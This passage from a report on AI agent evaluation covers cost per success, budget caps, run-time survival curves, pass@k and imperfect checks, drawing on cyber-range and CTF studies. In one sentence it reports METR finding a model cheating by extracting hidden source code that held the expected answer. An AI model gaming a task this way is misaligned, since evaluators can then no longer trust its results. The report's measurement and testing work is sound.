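If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. If each run costs about c, then:

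cost per success ≥ c / (3/n) = nc / 3

If every run fails, the 95% lower bound on the cost per success is about a third of the total spent, nc. After 60 failed runs at $5 each, an evaluator could say that a success probably costs at least $100. The approximation is slightly low for small experiments. For ten failed runs at $10 each, it gives $33, while the exact bound is $39. There is no upper bound, because the agent may be unable to do the task at any price.

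Irregular recommends that evaluators report how much they spent on unsolved tasks, and contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. If each sum paid for many similar runs, the lower bounds on the cost of a success would be about $3,300 and 67 cents, and the second is too low to be reassuring. Both bounds apply only to the tested agent at the tested cap, since a longer run might succeed where many short ones failed.

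### How the cap changes the answer

A cap limits what the evaluator pays for a failed run, but it also makes slow runs fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The ten-run example shows both effects. Lowering the cap from $10 would have stopped some runs earlier, but runs 9 and 10 would still have cost $1 each.

| Cap | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Extra cost of the last success gained |
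|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $18 | $18.00 | $18 |
| $3 | 2 | $25 | $12.50 | $7 |
| $4 | 3 | $31 | $10.33 | $6 |
| $7 | 4 | $46 | $11.50 | $15 |
| $10 | 4 | $58 | $14.50 | No success gained for $12 |

The cost per success falls as long as each new success costs less than the current average. Raising the cap from $3 to $4 adds a third success for $6, which lowers the average. Raising the cap to $7 adds a fourth for $15, which increases the average. Raising it to $10 adds no successes and makes the failures more expensive.

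UK AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in real tests. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that both organisations gave models released up to November 2025 much larger budgets than usual: 50 million tokens per run at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both harnesses condensed the history of long runs so the agents could continue. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the large budgets than older ones.

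These long runs were fairly cheap. UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average under the 50-million-token limit, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from less than $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. The main expense came from the number of runs, since a reliable estimate requires several attempts at each of many tasks.

UK AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several caps and looking for the lowest point, which it says gives a good estimate of capability without overspending. That seems right for estimating what a success costs, but results at the cap with the lowest cost per success can understate what a model can do. UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50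 million. The larger budget produces 6 times as many successes for up to 25 times the tokens, so it could raise the cost per success about fourfold while revealing a capability that the smaller one would miss.

The cap should depend on the purpose of the runs. A firm that wants the most findings for its money can use the cap with the lowest cost per finding. An institute looking for dangerous capabilities should keep raising the cap until the success rate stops improving or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker could pay. A later section covers whether the money would achieve more if spent on extra runs.

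Evaluators who log the cumulative cost at every step can later work out the results for any lower cap, but not for a higher one. This assumes the agent would have acted the same way under the lower cap, which may be wrong if the agent knows its budget. An evaluator who picks the cap with the lowest estimated cost should test it on new runs, because the lowest of five noisy estimates is likely to be too low. The $10.33 in the example is based on three successes.

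Cost caps can also change comparisons between agents. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software-testing tasks, compared two harnesses using the same Claude model. With a $3 cap, Claude Code succeeded on 70.6% of the tasks that involved writing new tests, and SWE-Agent on 59.5%. With a $1 cap, the figures were 44.2% and 18.8%, which widened the gap from 11.1 to 25.4 percentage points. The benchmark's software could check spending only after each model call, so a run could slightly exceed its cap. One call in a long conversation with an expensive model can use a noticeable part of a $1 budget.

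### Attack and defence under the same cap

A cap in dollars allows a fair comparison between models with different prices. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on both attack and defence, and capped most runs at $2.10. For the attack tasks, each model attempted 39 CTF challenges from the benchmark Cybench three times each. The agents didn't know their budgets, so Kassianik and colleagues could fairly replay the finished runs to see which would have succeeded under a cap of $0.80.

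Their published cost per solve is about three times the cost per success as defined here, apparently because they divided the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $94.58, but one round of 39 runs capped at $2.10 each could cost at most about $82, so the total must cover more than one round. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of successes in all three rounds.

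| Model | Cap | Success rate | Published cost per solve | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 (replay) | 76.1% | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $0.42 | $0.14 |

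With DeepSeek v4 Flash, successes under the lower cap cost $0.34 on average, while raising the cap produced 12 more for $18.45, or about $1.54 each. The additional successes were more expensive, but $1.54 is still a small price for revealing a capability that would have been missed under the lower cap.

Kassianik and colleagues call DeepSeek v4 Flash the most cost-efficient model, but this depends on comparing its $0.80 result with other models' $2.10 results. When both models had a $2.10 cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded more often and cost less per success. GPT-5.5's tokens are more expensive, but it probably made up for this by making fewer tool calls, about 21 per run compared with 145 for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

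GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer than one challenge in ten, but it has the lowest cost per success in the table because it refused 106 of its 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. Cost per success should therefore always be reported with the success rate.

The defence tasks were 31 questions about two recorded security incidents, which agents answered by searching logs. Kassianik and colleagues added the price of outside lookups to the cost of tokens, including $1.29 for each purchase of a domain's registration history. They charged the full price even when the harness reused an earlier response, so the totals would reflect what a real investigation costs. The totals exclude the log servers, storage and the time of human analysts.

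More spending helped much less here. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 93.9%. With both models capped at $2.10, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $28.80 in total and made 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $43.50 and made 4,450. A model with cheap tokens can therefore cost more overall if it searches inefficiently.

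Memorised answers may have lowered the measured cost per correct answer in the defence results. The incidents have been public for years, and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points from the questions alone, without logs or tools. An answer recalled from training costs a few cents at most, so a correct answer from the same agents would probably cost more on a new incident.

### Open-weight and closed models

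Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service or partners. In its comparison of the two kinds, UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

However, models don't all make the same progress with the same number of tokens. On the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro fell behind even the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's figures for narrow tasks are a better guide to value because they include only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt, so the mean cost per run equals the cost per success.

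| Pair | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

These ratios may not hold for harder tasks. If the open-weight model fails more often, its cost per success rises, and low token prices don't help on a task it can't solve. But if its cost per run stayed the same, DeepSeek V4-Pro's success rate could fall to about 2% before a success cost as much as one from Opus 4.5 on a task that Opus always solves.

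UK AISI calculated the costs for open-weight models from the developers' advertised prices but ran the models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed.

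## Measuring how long runs take

How long a run takes matters regardless of its cost. A nightly security test has to finish by morning, and a slow attack gives defenders more time to notice it. Run times are hard to measure fairly because the slowest runs are the most likely to reach a cap, which leaves their full duration unknown.

### Where the time goes

The wall-clock time of a run is the time from its start to its end. The table breaks it down for the invented 100-call run from the previous section, which cost $5.98. In this example, the model takes 2 seconds to read the conversation at each call and then writes 50 tokens per second. The agent runs 90 quick commands and ten four-minute scans.

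| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model generation | The model reads the conversation and writes its next output | 20 min |
| Tool execution | Commands and scans run | 43 min |
| Waiting | Requests queue at the provider, or the harness pauses to stay within the provider's limits | 5 min |
| Retries | Two requests fail, and the harness pauses and sends them again | 2 min |
| Total | | 70 min |

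A model twice as fast would shorten this run by only 10 minutes. Tools also took up most of the elapsed time in Erdem's runs.

This breakdown requires the harness to log when each request and each command starts and ends. The parts add up to the elapsed time only if the agent does one thing at a time. If the model writes while a scan runs in the background, the overlap counts twice.

Evaluators also must decide whether to count waiting time. Inspect, UK AISI's harness, can cap a run's total time or its "working time", which leaves out retries after rate limits and waits for shared resources. Working time is fairer for comparing two models, since a busy provider would otherwise make one look slow. Total time is the right measure for someone who needs the result by a deadline.

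### Why time doesn't follow tokens or money

In the 100-call run, the model read 9.9 million tokens from the cache and wrote 50,000. The reading and the writing each cost about $2, but the reading took about 3 minutes and the writing about 17. Two runs with the same number of tokens can therefore take very different amounts of time, depending on how many the model wrote.

Tools further weaken the link between token use and run time, because a scan takes time but uses no tokens while it runs. A failed request usually adds little or nothing to the bill, but the pause before the next attempt can last minutes.

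Slow tools can still raise the cost indirectly if they run longer than the five minutes the provider's cache lasts. If the ten scans took 8 minutes each instead of 4 and were spread evenly through the run, the run would use the same number of tokens but last 40 minutes longer and cost roughly $10 more.

### The bias in timing only the successes

In the ten-run example from the first section, the four successes took 20, 35, 40 and 90 minutes, so the median success took 37.5 minutes. But only two of the ten runs solved the task in under 40 minutes. The median leaves out four other runs because they were slow and were still going after 120 minutes.

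This bias can make an agent look faster when the evaluator lowers the cap, even though its speed hasn't changed. With a 60-minute cap, the 90-minute run would fail and the median time for successful runs would be 35 minutes. With a 30-minute cap, only the first run would succeed and the median would be 20 minutes.

Counting the capped runs as exactly 120 minutes is also wrong, because they would have taken at least that long. Some would eventually have succeeded, as UK AISI found when it gave models larger token budgets.

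A survival curve includes unfinished runs without requiring a guess about how they would have ended. Medical researchers use these curves to show the share of patients still alive at each point after a treatment. For an agent, the curve shows the share of runs that have not yet solved the task. It starts at 100% and drops each time a run succeeds. A censored (unfinished) run counts as unsolved until it stops, then leaves the count without causing a drop.

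The standard estimate, called Kaplan–Meier, is:

S(t) = Π (1 − d_i / n_i)

The product covers every time up to t at which a run succeeded. d_i is the number of successes at that time, and n_i is the number of runs being followed just before it.

The result for the ten-run example depends on how the evaluator treats run 9, in which the agent wrongly declared itself finished after 10 minutes. The outage ended run 10 after 5 minutes, so that run is censored before the first success either way.

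| Time of success | Unsolved, if run 9 is censored | Unsolved, if run 9 could never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| 35 min | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 40 min | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 90 min | 50.0% | 55.6% |

In the middle column, eight runs are still being followed at 20 minutes, so the first success lowers the curve by one eighth. The curve falls to 50% at 90 minutes, the estimated median time to solve the task. In the last column, run 9 stays in the count as a permanent failure. The curve never falls to 50%, so there is no median within the two hours.

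The last column describes this agent better. Censoring assumes that a run would have continued like the others if nothing had interrupted it. That is reasonable for the outage, which was unrelated to the task, and for the four runs still going at the cap. But the agent ended run 9 itself, and another hour would not have produced the flag.

When there is no median, the evaluator can report the share of runs that succeed by a fixed time. Here it is 44% within two hours, with a Wilson interval of 19–73%. A curve based on nine or ten runs is only a rough guide, as the width of this interval shows.

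Caps on tokens or money need more care than caps on time, because they stop some runs earlier than others, while a time cap stops every run at the same point. The runs stopped earliest may be those in which the agent is quickly using up tokens on an approach that won't work. If the evaluator treats them as ordinary censored runs, they are assuming that these runs were as likely to succeed as the ones that continued, which makes the agent look faster than it is.

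### Running several attempts at once

An evaluator who needs one success quickly can start several runs at the same time. The next table shows the effect for the ten-run example. Each batch is drawn at random from the ten runs, with repeats allowed, and a new batch starts if every run in the previous one fails. The calculation assumes that each run's cost builds up at a steady rate.

| Runs at once | Average wait for a success | Average cost if the rest stop at the first success | Average cost if every run finishes |
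|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 min | $14.50 | $14.50 |
| 3 | 72 min | $14.70 | $22.20 |
| 10 | 28 min | $20.80 | $58.40 |

Running three attempts at once cuts the wait by more than half but doesn't save money, because the evaluator still pays for the runs that don't succeed. The cost stays almost the same if the harness stops the other runs at the first success, but if it lets them finish, the evaluator also pays for any additional successes.

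Running ten attempts at once raises the cost, even if the harness promptly stops the others once one succeeds. No run in the example succeeds in less than 20 minutes, so the evaluator pays for the opening steps of about ten runs to get one flag. The increase would be smaller for an agent that sometimes succeeded almost immediately. In some cases, parallel runs could even save money, because a quick success in one would cut short a long, expensive failure in another.

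Parallel runs also need separate copies of the target, or one run's changes could help or hinder the others. The runs can slow each other down if they share a machine or reach the provider's request limit, and one outage can stop the whole batch.

A report of a fast result should therefore include the number of parallel runs, because "solved in 28 minutes" means something different for ten copies of an agent than for one.

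### The Zero Energy range

In a UK AISI test from late 2026, two models succeeded so consistently that only time and cost separated them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier range, "The Last Ones". Unlike that range, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

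UK AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The title of Constantin's article refers to this run, but the model's median time was 15.4 hours, 2.9 times as long, and its median cost was 3.4 times as high.

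GPT-6 Astra typically took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost 2.6 times as much. Success rates alone would have shown no difference between them. The median times don't show how much the two models' run times overlapped; measuring that would require the time of every run.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in twelve runs from 10 to 13 November. The fastest run took 5.3 hours and the median was 15.4 hours, so the twelve runs must have taken at least 134 hours in total. That is more than the 96 hours in four days, which means some runs must have overlapped.

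Time and cost rose together in this test. The fastest run and the two pairs of medians work out at $9 to $11 an hour, although a model's median time and median cost may come from different runs. The rate can differ in other tests. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 engineering design tasks, and its best combination of model and harness averaged 63 minutes, 27 million tokens and $17.18 per task, or about $16 an hour.

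The cost per success depends on the mean cost of a run, so $168 only approximates it. A few very expensive runs would pull the mean above the median.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so the run's time is censored. Leaving the run out has little effect on the median, since including it could move the median at most halfway to the next run time in sorted order. The effect on the success rate is larger. Counting the interrupted run as a failure gives 11 of 12, with a Wilson interval of 65–99%, compared with 74–100% for 11 of 11.

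GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 76% would have about a 4% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, and one with a rate of 90% would have a 28% chance. The interval applies only to this cyber range under these conditions, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model would break into other networks.

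UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its failures therefore show only that it didn't solve the range within the limits of the test, and an evaluator can't use them to estimate how long it typically takes to solve the range.

The conditions of the test affect what the times mean. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, repeats this warning in its abstract. Thesis9 describes several other conditions:

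- The range had automated security controls but no security team watching for attacks and responding. On a defended network, someone might have noticed a 15-hour attack and stopped it.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they began much like an attacker who already has a foothold. The times therefore leave out some or all of the work of getting in.
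- The models had no internet access, which may have made the task harder.
- The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

Of these, the foothold probably matters most for timing. The next version of the range will have separate tests for starting from outside and starting from a foothold, which should show how much time the mistake saved. Until then, 15.4 hours is best read as the time to compromise the network from a favourable starting point.

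The result is still impressive. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. The institute also saw the Astra models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with those five months, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares the time to pass a test with the time to build it. A comparison with human attackers would require measuring how long skilled people take to break in.

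### Time horizons measure human time

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a given probability. It is easily confused with the agent's running time. A model with a one-hour horizon might take five minutes or three hours to finish a task that takes a skilled person an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy is a running time, not a time horizon.

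To estimate time horizons for security work, UK AISI assigns each task in a set of narrow cyber tasks the time a human expert would need. It runs models on the tasks and compares their success rates with the expert times to estimate the task length, in expert time, at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

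Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, so an 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% horizon for the same model. The 80% is an average, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 solves each 16-minute task in most runs or solves most of those tasks in every run.

The human times are a weak point. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those. A different expert might also have been faster or slower.

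UK AISI keeps its token cap at 2.5 million so that results from different models and dates remain comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models in its analysis succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon, the task length at which success falls to 80%. The calculation requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

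Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks. UK AISI measured the uncertainty by resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. The upper limits for these two models were very high because the tasks were too short to show where performance would start to drop.

A horizon also depends on what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research non-profit that estimates horizons for software tasks, found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. If an evaluator counts such runs as successes, the horizon includes tasks that the model didn't solve in the intended way.

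Horizons are most useful for following progress over time. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold per year. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold per year. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded both trends, though the institute couldn't tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration. UK AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

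## Why repeated attempts raise the success rate

If an agent solves a task with probability p on every attempt and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 40%, pass@k is 64% for two attempts and 92% for five.

Extra attempts bring diminishing returns because each one matters only if all the earlier ones failed. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 40%, the first attempt adds 40 percentage points to the overall success rate and the fifth adds 5. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 6 attempts when p is 40%, about 300 when it is 1%, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%, while retrying never helps if p is zero.

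### Why a benchmark gains less than a single task

A benchmark score of 40% rises to 92% with five attempts only if the agent solves every task 40% of the time. If it always solves the same 40% of the tasks and never the rest, the score stays at 40%. Most benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes, as in this invented set of five tasks:

| Task | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
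| A | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 99.8% | 100% |
| C | 30% | 83% | 100% |
| D | 9% | 38% | 99% |
| E | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 40% | 65% | 88% |

Task C gains the most from five attempts. Task A has little room to improve, and success on task E is too rare for four more attempts to matter much. After 50 attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from task E, so further gains in the average success rate depend almost entirely on that task.

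In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88%.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

The best-known early study of large numbers of attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), ran a coding agent 250 times on each of the 300 software faults in SWE-bench Lite. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the faults. At least one of the 250 attempts solved 56%, compared with 43% for the best system of the time in a single attempt.

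That is a big improvement, but it took 250 attempts. Five attempts solved about 30% of the faults, compared with the 58% they would have solved if every fault had been equally hard.

Brown and colleagues also gave smaller models 10,000 attempts at each mathematics and programming problem. Gemma-2B's success rate on a set of programming contest problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

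In many of the curves, the negative logarithm of the success rate roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts. Once most tasks have a success, this quantity is close to the failure rate, so each doubling of attempts cuts the remaining failures by about the same proportion. This seems odd at first, because the formula for a single task predicts a much faster, exponential fall.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked 128 mathematics problems individually and found that the failure rate on each fell exponentially with repeated attempts. Only the average failure rate across problems follows a power law, because of the problems with very low success probabilities.

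A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the success probabilities of the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

On average, 10% of tasks remain unsolved after nine attempts, and 1% after 99. For a single task with a 50% chance of success per attempt, reducing the chance that every attempt fails from 10% to 1% takes only three or four more attempts.

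The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those whose success probability per attempt, p, is below about 1/k. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of tasks with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and so is the average failure rate after k attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, if the average failure rate follows this power law, the density of tasks near p = 0 must have this form.

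When b is small, extra attempts raise the success rate slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite attempts, leaving out 34 faults whose tests gave inconsistent results, and estimated b at 0.12. At that value, doubling the number of attempts removes about 8% of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes about 320 times as many attempts.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per task don't determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Fitting such a curve to a few runs per task therefore can't establish the success rate for a thousand runs, but the choice of method can make the estimate more accurate. Schaeffer and colleagues found that estimating the distribution of p first, then calculating the curve from it, gave an error about ten times smaller on artificial data than fitting the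 curve directly.

In the 40% example, the simplest case, one run per task gives only the average success rate, which is compatible with a pass@5 anywhere from 40% to 92%. More runs narrow the range but don't remove the uncertainty. An agent that fails a task ten times in a row might have no chance of solving it, or it might have a 5% chance per attempt, in which case at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Any forecast therefore depends on an assumption about the hardest tasks, which have the least data. The paper recommends reading each forecast alongside the full range of values that the runs allow.

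### Four ways a retry can help

A new attempt lets the agent start over without a bad choice it made early in the last one. In Erdem's experiment, for example, a second attempt would usually have succeeded where 8 Gemini runs stopped early because the agent thought the server was switched off.

A new attempt can also follow a different strategy, as GPT-4o-mini's attempts did in the same experiment, even if nothing went wrong the first time. This helps most when a target has several flaws and one run finds only some of them.

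Fresh starts and changes of strategy are both plain repetition. The agent begins each attempt with the same information and the same success probability p, so the formula applies.

Unlike repeated attempts, a longer run changes p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An agent that needs 20 million tokens to solve a task will fail under a cap of 10 million per attempt, however many attempts it makes.

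Feedback from earlier attempts also changes p, because later attempts start with more information. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, measured how much this helps. Six models attempted each task in five non-security benchmarks five times under each of two conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the agent learned whether each answer was right (or, on a medical benchmark, how many points it earned), and in the other it learned only that the harness had saved the answer.

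On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference to the final success rate on the other three benchmarks, but agents needed fewer attempts with it on the command-line tasks in TerminalBench. They achieved 90% of their gain there by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without.

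The gains without feedback come partly from the scoring. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so an any-of-k rule applied even within a single run. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. A reader who sees "one run per task" could easily miss these extra attempts.

An earlier attempt can also change the target for later ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that a different model had left on the system under test, which saved it time and money. If the target is not reset between attempts, an evaluator might attribute a success to repetition when it was partly due to progress from the previous run.

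### Longer runs or more runs

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. The next table uses the ten-run example from the first section and a maximum budget of $20.

| Cap per run | Number of runs | Chance per run | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| $2 | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| $4 | 5 | 30% | 83% |
| $10 | 2 | 40% | 64% |

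Five medium-length runs work best here. Two long runs waste money on attempts that won't finish, while twenty very short runs fail because $1 per run is never enough for the agent to solve the task.

McFadyen and colleagues made the same comparison with real runs. They compared how often a run succeeded within the full budget with the chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed with a tenth of the budget each. The results are averages over six models.

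| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten runs start to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
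| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

Splitting the budget helped a lot on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. It helped much less, and only near the largest budgets, on the other three, where the agent has to use tools and build on its earlier work. Security tasks are more like these three, and probably closest to TerminalBench, since its agents work through a command line.

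The comparison somewhat favors short runs, because many of the long runs stopped before reaching the token cap, while ten fresh starts under the same cap could use more tokens. A separate check ended a run when the agent kept submitting the same answer. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, this check ended 92–100% of the runs that received no feedback. The figures for ten runs are also imprecise, because each task had at most ten runs to draw on.

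Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs on all five benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.6, ten short runs did worse than one long run on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, though FrontierMath had only twelve tasks. Stronger models may be better at recovering from their own mistakes, which would make starting over less useful.

The study's security data show that larger budgets raise scores, but not how best to divide them. Evidence on cyber ranges favors long runs more clearly. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on the 32-step range "The Last Ones" and a 7-step industrial range. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and the best single run in the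 AISI tests completed 22.

According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the 32-step range until it had at least 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would have used as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but none would have completed the range, because each run has to start the attack again.

UK AISI also found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run of a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. This suggests that many tasks have a minimum token budget below which p is practically zero. The minimum will probably fall as models become more efficient.

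A low token cap therefore lowers success most on the longest tasks. One recent model's 80% time horizon for security tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The joint budget study by UK AISI and Irregular, covered earlier, is consistent with this. It seems best to raise the cap until the hardest task of interest is possible, and only then spend money on more runs.

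### What happens when the check is imperfect

A success among many attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. But when they used majority voting or a scoring model to choose one answer per problem, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same increase in attempts, because these methods failed to select most of the additional right answers.

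A captured flag largely solves this problem for CTF tasks, where wrong attempts do no harm apart from their cost. Other checks sometimes accept a failed attempt, and repetition makes such a false pass more likely, just as it makes a success more likely. If a check wrongly accepts a failed attempt with probability e, then N failed attempts produce at least one false pass with probability 1 − (1 − e)^N. If e is 1%, that probability is about 10% for ten failed attempts and 63% for a hundred.

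The share of passes that are false is:

(1 − p)e / [p + (1 − p)e]

If a check wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, 1.5% of its passes are false when the agent succeeds 40% of the time, half are false when it succeeds 1% of the time, and 91% are false when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. A check that works well on easy tasks can therefore be nearly worthless on the hard ones that need the most attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic check, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts needed. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

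McFadyen and colleagues tested whether judging errors could explain their results. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. Ten attempts would therefore add at most about half a percentage point of false success, far less than the 18.9 points gained by splitting the budget.

Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench probably comes from errors in the judge's scores, which were often too high or too low by more than 0.2 on a scale where full marks are 1. McFadyen and colleagues' defence of this result is less convincing. They argue that the errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions. The errors would cancel in an average, but pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten runs scores above a threshold, so more attempts mean more chances for an error to push a score over it.

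*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that adding language models as judges can make false acceptance more likely if the judges miss the same errors. An evaluator who switches to a new model should therefore remeasure the check's error rate.

### A hundred runs to find one kernel flaw

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, shows what an imperfect check means in security work. Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too. In each of the 100 runs, the model received a single question with about 3,300 lines of code attached. It had no tools and did not run in a loop, so the experiment tested repeated sampling from a model, not an agent.

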